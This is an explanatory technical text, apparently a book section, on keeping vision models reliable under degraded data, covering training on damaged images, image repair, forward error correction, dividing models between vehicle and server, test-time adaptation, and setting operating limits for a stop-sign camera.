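Two studies from 2022 reported different benefits from training on damaged data. Chuprov and colleagues sent images over a wireless network that lost data and found that retraining classifiers on the damaged images made them more robust, although the effect of poor data could vary with the type of data and system. Chang and Fu tried the same idea on video and gained at most 3.0 percentage points.

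The first group published detailed figures two years later in *Robust Training on the Edge* (2024). Chuprov, Zatsarenko and colleagues trained the VGG16 network to tell stop signs from other traffic signs, leaving its pattern-detecting layers unchanged and training only a new final layer. The table shows the network's accuracy on damaged images.

| Training images | 5% loss, 128-byte buffer | 5% loss, 256-byte buffer | 20% loss, 512-byte buffer |
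|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.2% | 74.7% | 66.9% |
| Damaged in the same way as the test images | 82.1% | 93.4% | 80.2% |
| Mixture of original and damaged | 74.5% | 80.1% | 73.8% |

Retraining on images with matching damage raised accuracy by 12 to 19 points. Part of this gain may come from extra training, because the retrained models started from the model already trained on the original images. The models retrained on the mixture had the same advantage but gained only 4 to 7 points, so matching the damage probably accounts for most of the remaining gain.

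The absolute scores are hard to judge because the collection was unbalanced, with about 600 stop signs and more than 3,000 other signs. If the test images had the same proportions, a program that never labeled anything a stop sign would be about 83% accurate.

Chang and Fu trained a model to recognise actions in HMDB51 clips, replacing about half of the training clips with damaged copies. When the damage came from packet loss alone, accuracy at 20% loss rose from 33.9% to 36.9%. At 1% and 10% loss it rose by only 0.4 points, and on undamaged clips it fell from 64.8% to 59.9%. The next table gives the results for the simulated network links, with each model trained on clips damaged by the link it was tested on. The last column is for a model that was trained on undamaged clips of 144 lines instead of 240 and received its test clips at that size too.

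| Link | Ordinary training | Training on damaged clips | Smaller video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nepal to India, Wi-Fi | 43.3% | 41.9% | 55.2% |
| Mexico to California, mobile | 37.7% | 37.2% | 50.4% |
| Brazil to Colombia, mobile | 43.7% | 42.9% | 49.9% |
| Within India, wired | 64.2% | 60.8% | 60.4% |

Training on damaged clips lowered accuracy on all four links, although the paper's text reports a gain of 0.7 points on the Mexico link. Sending smaller video worked much better on the slow links because less of each clip was lost. It lowered accuracy on undamaged clips by 3.3 points, and the drop would be larger in a task that depends on small objects, such as finding distant signs.

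The two studies probably disagree because a model can relearn blurred evidence but not missing evidence. A smeared stop sign may still have a red area and part of its outline, and retraining can teach the network to rely on those. The slow links also cut off the end of many clips, and if the action was in the missing part, no training can bring it back. Suppose a share s of the damaged inputs still contains enough evidence, and the model has to guess among K equally common classes for the rest. Its accuracy can then be at most

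s + (1 − s) ÷ K

If s is 0.8, the limit is 90% for two classes and about 80% for the 51 classes of HMDB51. This is another reason the stop-sign task is easier.

Incomplete data can still contain enough evidence for correct classification. A handwritten digit, for example, can lose part of a stroke and remain recognisable from the rest. Marquard, Wright and Marcia (2022) improved the classification of handwritten digits by training on images altered to imitate data loss.

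Chang and Fu's separate tests partly support this explanation. Training on clips damaged by packet loss helped a little at high loss rates, but training on clips shortened by low bandwidth reduced accuracy at every bandwidth tested, even at 100 megabits per second, where clips arrive almost whole. Shortened clips may therefore also be bad training examples, since a clip labelled "jump" may end before the jump.

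Kim, Song and Park (2026), in *TERA*, found a larger benefit for images that had lost detail but no packets. They shrank underwater photographs, compressed them, and enlarged them again. They then compared an ordinary YOLOv8s detector with one retrained on such images and with their own repair method, scoring each by average precision over several IoU thresholds.

| Test images | Ordinary detector | Retrained detector | Repaired images, ordinary detector |
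|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.7 | 61.4 | 66.4 |
| Reduced in size | 60.3 | 59.9 | 65.7 |
| Compressed | 57.0 | 58.2 | 61.9 |
| Both | 37.7 | 48.1 | 50.0 |
| Both, with a codec not used in training | 42.2 | 50.8 | 53.2 |

Retraining raised the detector's score by 10.4 points on images with both kinds of damage but lowered it by 4.3 points on the originals. Some of that drop may have come from the retrained detector's less varied training images, which were only mirrored, while the ordinary detector's also varied in colour, scale and position.

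Whether retraining is worthwhile depends on how often damage occurs. If it gains g points on damaged images and costs c points on good ones, it raises the average only when the share of damaged images exceeds roughly

c ÷ (c + g)

For the underwater detector, this is 4.3 ÷ 14.7, or 29%. For the action network at 20% packet loss, it is 4.9 ÷ 7.9, or 62%, and few networks lose that many packets most of the time. An operator could keep both versions and use an input check to choose between them, but the check's mistakes would add to the model's.

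### Repairing the image before detection

The repair method leaves the detector unchanged. One network adjusts the pixels of the received image, guided by the detector's intermediate features. A second network compares the detector's features before and after this adjustment and corrects them further. Neither network receives the original image or the compression settings.

Repair can make an image look more like those the detector was trained on, although it cannot recover the discarded data. Kim and colleagues trained both networks to improve detection rather than appearance, which seems to matter. On images with both kinds of damage, an existing network for enhancing underwater photographs, retrained for the task, raised the detector's score only from 37.7 to 38.9. Adjusting the pixels with their method raised it to 48.3, and their full method raised it to 50.0.

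Repairing the images increased the processing time from 5.0 to 25.8 milliseconds per image on an H200, a powerful data-centre processor. A small computer would take longer, perhaps too long for the result to be useful. The repaired images also scored almost 16 points below the originals. The test covered only one type of detector and did not include packet loss.

Other methods reconstruct damaged or missing video frames from those that arrived, and *Media Meets Communication in 6G* (2026) describes several. They can plausibly continue a car's movement through a short gap, but they can't show a pedestrian who stepped onto the road during the gap.

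### Resending and repair packets

Resending lost packets uses little extra data. If each packet independently has a 1% chance of being lost, a packet and its replacement are both lost about once in 10,000 times, so a block of ten packets is still incomplete after one round of resending about once in 1,000 times. But the replacement arrives at least one round trip late. With the median 5G round trip of 68 milliseconds, one resend may fit within a 100-millisecond deadline, but a second will not.

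Resending also requires memory. *Federated Learning Robustness on Real World Data in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Korobeinikov, Chuprov and colleagues, 2024) explains that devices along the route must store packets until they are delivered. Traffic systems often lack the storage, power and computing capacity for this, so they use UDP.

Forward error correction sends repair packets in advance. Suppose three packets contain the numbers 5, 8 and 3. The sender adds one repair packet with their sum, 16, and another with a weighted sum, 1 × 5 + 2 × 8 + 3 × 3 = 30. If the first two packets are lost, the receiver knows that they add up to 13 and that the first plus twice the second is 21. The second must therefore be 8 and the first 5. Practical codes use a form of arithmetic that keeps repair packets the same size as the others. With an ideal code, a block of k packets plus r repair packets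 survives the loss of any r of them. If the network loses packets independently with probability p, the block fails with probability

P(fail) = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from r + 1 to n

where n is k + r and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i packets from n. Ten packets without repair all arrive with probability 0.99¹⁰, or 0.90. With two repair packets, the block fails only if at least three of the 12 are lost, which happens about twice in 10,000 blocks.

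The table also covers a higher loss rate and the simple burst model from the packet-loss discussion, in which a burst removes ten packets in a row on average.

| Repair packets per ten | Extra data | Failures per 10,000 blocks, 1% independent loss | 5% independent loss | 1% loss in bursts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 956 | 4,013 | 190 |
| 1 | 10% | 52 | 1,019 | 171 |
| 2 | 20% | 2 | 196 | 154 |

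Bursts make the repair packets almost useless, because a burst that hits a block usually removes more than two packets.

Interleaving reduces this problem by sending packets from several blocks in turn. With five blocks, a burst of ten packets removes two from each, and the receiver can repair all five. At the example video's 188 packets per second, however, one block takes about 53 milliseconds to send and five interleaved blocks take 266, during which a car at 15 metres per second travels four metres. About 35% of the bursts in this model last longer than ten packets, and many of those would still cause failures.

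The right number of repair packets also changes with network conditions. *ResiComp* (2025) reports that most real-time systems add repair packets only after losses have damaged some frames and remove them only after the losses have stopped. If congestion causes the losses, the extra packets can make them worse.

Codec designers can instead limit the damage from each missing packet. *Towards Loss-Resilient Image Coding for Unstable Satellite Networks* (2025) describes coding neighbouring blocks of an image independently and sending them in separate packets, which makes the file larger because the codec can no longer use the similarities between blocks. *Every Packet Counts* (2026) spreads the information across packets. In one test image, losing four of eight packets lowered the signal-to-noise ratio by 1.5 decibels, raising the mean squared pixel error by about 41%. These figures measure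 picture quality, and the effect on a detector might be larger or smaller. *ResPCC* (2026) trains a codec for laser scans with simulated packet loss of up to 50% half of the time and with complete data the other half, so that the codec learns to handle both.

None of these methods helps when the connection fails completely, and they cannot correct noise or blur from the camera.

### Dividing the model between vehicle and server

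A vehicle can run the first layers of a model and send their output, called features, to a server that runs the rest. In *Bandwidth-adaptive Cloud-Assisted 360-Degree 3D Perception for Autonomous Vehicles*, Hawlader, Meireles and colleagues (2026) tested this with a model that uses six cameras to locate objects. The vehicle had a Jetson Orin computer, and the server had four graphics processors.

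Before sending the features, the vehicle replaces the lowest and highest tenth of the values with the nearest remaining value, then compresses the result without further loss. For 32-bit features from the first layer, this reduced the data rate from 520 to 10.5 megabits per second at ten frames per second.

The researchers scored accuracy with the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), which ranges from 0 to 1. Half of the score is mean average precision, and the other half reflects errors in position, size, direction, speed and other attributes.

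| Where the model runs | Number format | Total delay | NDS | Features sent (megabits per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle only | 32-bit | 491.9 milliseconds | 0.52 | none |
| Vehicle only | 8-bit | 198.9 milliseconds | 0.51 | none |
| Divided after layer 1 | 32-bit | 128.7 milliseconds | 0.52 | 10.5 |
| Divided after layer 2 | 16-bit | 84.7 milliseconds | 0.49 | 6.6 |
| Divided after layer 3 | 16-bit | 88.7 milliseconds | 0.47 | 5.6 |
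| Divided after layer 5 | 8-bit | 61.9 milliseconds | 0.43 | 4.1 |

The fastest setting took 61.9 milliseconds and used 4.1 megabits per second, but its NDS was 17% lower than the full-precision model's. Lower precision explains only part of the drop, since dividing the model after layer 5 gave an NDS of 0.46 even with 32-bit numbers. Clipping the features probably reduced accuracy more in the deeper layers. Hawlader and colleagues recommend dividing after layer 3 with 16-bit numbers for a 100-millisecond deadline, but dividing after layer 2 was faster and more accurate.

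These accuracy figures do not include the effect of lost packets, because the researchers measured delay on real roads but calculated accuracy from stored images. The vehicle sent its features over UDP, and at the fastest setting each frame takes about 51 kilobytes, or 37 packets of 1,400 bytes. If each packet independently had a 1% chance of being lost, all 37 would arrive only 69% of the time. A missing packet can make the rest of a compressed file unreadable, so accuracy on a poor connection could be much lower than 0.43.

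Hawlader and colleagues also describe software that estimates the bandwidth before each frame and chooses the most accurate setting expected to meet the deadline. They tested it on 654 seconds of bandwidth measurements from a drive in Porto. With all the bandwidth available, average accuracy was about 15% higher than with the fastest fixed setting and within 5% of the best one. With half the bandwidth, it was about 10% higher than with the fastest setting. This assumes the software can estimate bandwidth reliably. If no setting is expected to meet the deadline, the software picks the fastest, and the result may be late.

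A vehicle that depends on the server gets no detections when the connection fails. It therefore needs a complete local model as well, which takes up some of the computing power that dividing the model was meant to save.

### Adapting the model during use

Test-time adaptation changes a model while it processes new images, without knowing the right answers. The simplest version updates the statistics in normalization layers, which keep a network's intermediate values in a familiar range:

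output = a × (value − mean) ÷ standard deviation + b

Suppose a feature had a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 on the training images. In low-contrast images, its mean falls to 6 and its standard deviation to 1. With the stored statistics, a value of 7 becomes (7 − 10) ÷ 2 = −1.5, far below average. With current statistics, it becomes (7 − 6) ÷ 1 = 1, which is again above average. This example omits the constants a and b.

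TENT, a widely used method, also adjusts a and b to make the model's answers more certain. It minimises the entropy of the class probabilities, −Σ p log p, which is 0.69 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and 0.33 for 0.9 and 0.1. According to *WISE-ATTA* (2026), TENT relies on the idea that many changes in the input lower a model's confidence without changing its answer. But when the answer is wrong, TENT makes the model more certain of it.

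Other methods use two copies of the model. A "teacher" labels each incoming image, and a "student" learns to predict those labels from altered versions of the images. The teacher's weights then move slightly towards the student's. *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (Amar and Lindenbaum, 2026) adds a step called SCALAR, which prevents the labels from concentrating on a few classes. SCALAR stores the last 1,024 predictions and rescales them so that all classes appear about equally often.

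On the most severe ImageNet-C images, the error rate was 55.8% without adaptation, 38.1% with the two copies alone, and 36.1% with SCALAR, so most of the improvement came from the two copies. TENT had an error rate of 51.0% in the same comparison, although the settings differed between methods.

Adaptation can also ruin a model. In another test, Amar and Lindenbaum applied TENT to a ResNet-50 at three learning rates, which control how much each update changes the model. They measured errors on corrupted images during adaptation and on clean images afterwards.

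| Learning rate | TENT, corrupted | TENT, clean | TENT with SCALAR, corrupted | TENT with SCALAR, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 67.5% | 32.9% | 66.5% | 30.9% |
| Higher | 88.3% | 97.1% | 67.4% | 37.1% |
| Highest | 95.9% | 99.6% | 69.8% | 43.3% |

At both higher rates, TENT collapsed in all three runs: the model ended up predicting only a few classes, whatever the image showed. SCALAR prevented this, but the model still lost some of its accuracy on clean images. An ordinary ResNet-50 misclassifies about 24% of them.

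An uneven mix of classes makes collapse more likely. When 50 of the 1,000 classes made up 84% of the images, the two-copy method collapsed in two of three runs at its fastest setting. A traffic camera, which mostly records cars, produces a similarly uneven stream. *GoTTA be Diverse* (2026) describes the most realistic test as one where conditions change over time and some classes dominate. SCALAR's equal targets can also cause errors when the mix is uneven. When only 50 classes appeared and adaptation was cautious, the existing method EATA ended with an error rate of 44.2% alone and 48.7% with SCALAR.

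Confidence gives no warning of collapse. In the uneven stream at the fastest setting, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 73 percentage points without SCALAR and 7 with it. An operator can instead monitor the effective number of classes in recent answers:

effective number = exp(−Σ q log q)

where q is each class's share of the answers. Four equally common classes give 4, while shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give about 1.2. A sudden fall suggests collapse, although a street with nothing but cars on it would give the same result.

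*The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) cites two other safeguards: restoring the original model at fixed intervals, and detecting collapse by comparing current statistics with those from training. Adaptation seems fairly safe on good data with an even mix of classes. In *Tail Cues, Principal Corrections* (2026), ten methods stayed within 0.4 percentage points of the unadapted model's 84.5% accuracy on 5,000 clean images.

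Adaptation suits lasting changes, such as a dirty lens or a lower bitrate. A burst of packet loss may end after two frames, before the model can adjust, and the updates it causes may make the model less accurate on the frames that follow. An attacker who can alter the images can also influence what the model learns from them.

### Setting an operating limit

Every remedy stops working once the data is degraded enough, so an operator needs to know when to stop relying on the model. An operating limit is the worst data quality at which the system still performs well enough for its purpose.

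The operator first chooses a measure that matches the application. For the stop-sign camera, this could be recall at the confidence threshold used in operation, counting any result that arrives after the deadline as a miss. The test should use the same camera, encoder, network settings, model and processor as the working system, with all remedies switched on.

The next step is to measure performance at several levels of each likely degradation, first separately and then in combination, because the combined loss can exceed the sum of the separate losses. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, reducing the image size lowered the ordinary detector's score by 5.4 points, and compression lowered it by 8.7. If the losses simply added up, the score for images with both would have been 51.6, but it was 37.7.

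The following invented results for the stop-sign camera show how this affects the limit. The minimum acceptable recall is 90%.

| Packet loss | Recall at 2 megabits per second | Recall at 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | 94% |
| 0.5% | 95% | 91% |
| 1% | 93% | 82% |

A packet loss of 1% and a bitrate of 1 megabit per second each look acceptable when tested separately, but together they reduce recall to 82%. The limit therefore has to be a set of permitted combinations rather than one number for each fault.

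A small test can also pass by luck. If the test contains n independent signs and measures a recall of r, a cautious operator can use the lower bound

r − 1.64 × √(r × (1 − r) ÷ n)

which the true recall exceeds with about 95% confidence. With 400 signs, a measured recall of 93% gives a bound of 90.9%, which passes. A recall of 91% gives 88.7%, which fails, and the operator would need about 2,200 signs to show that it meets the minimum. Neighbouring video frames of one sign are not independent, so they should not count as separate signs.

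The system cannot measure its own recall while running, so the limit has to use quantities it can observe, such as packet loss, bitrate, frame age and the results of input checks. These must be measured over a suitable period. At 188 packets per second, 1% loss means about two missing packets per second, too few for a reliable estimate. A ten-second period would include about 19 missing packets, but a short burst of loss can do damage before the average rises. The system should therefore also react immediately to a damaged keyframe or a long gap.

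Finally, the operator decides what happens when data quality falls below the limit. The system might first switch to a lower resolution or a local model, if tests have shown that this works well enough. If no tested setting meets the minimum, the server should report "no usable image" rather than "no stop sign", so that vehicles can slow down or rely on their own cameras. To keep the system from switching back and forth, the operator can require better conditions for returning to normal operation than for leaving it. For example, a system that leaves normal operation when loss exceeds 1% might return only after loss has stayed below 0.5% for 30 seconds.

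A strict limit also has drawbacks, as the clinics in Thailand found. Before adopting one, the operator should check recorded network and camera data to see how often quality falls below it. If this happens for several hours a day, the operator will need a better connection or camera, or a model that tolerates worse data. Any of these replacements will change the results, so the operator will have to repeat the tests before relying on the old limit.
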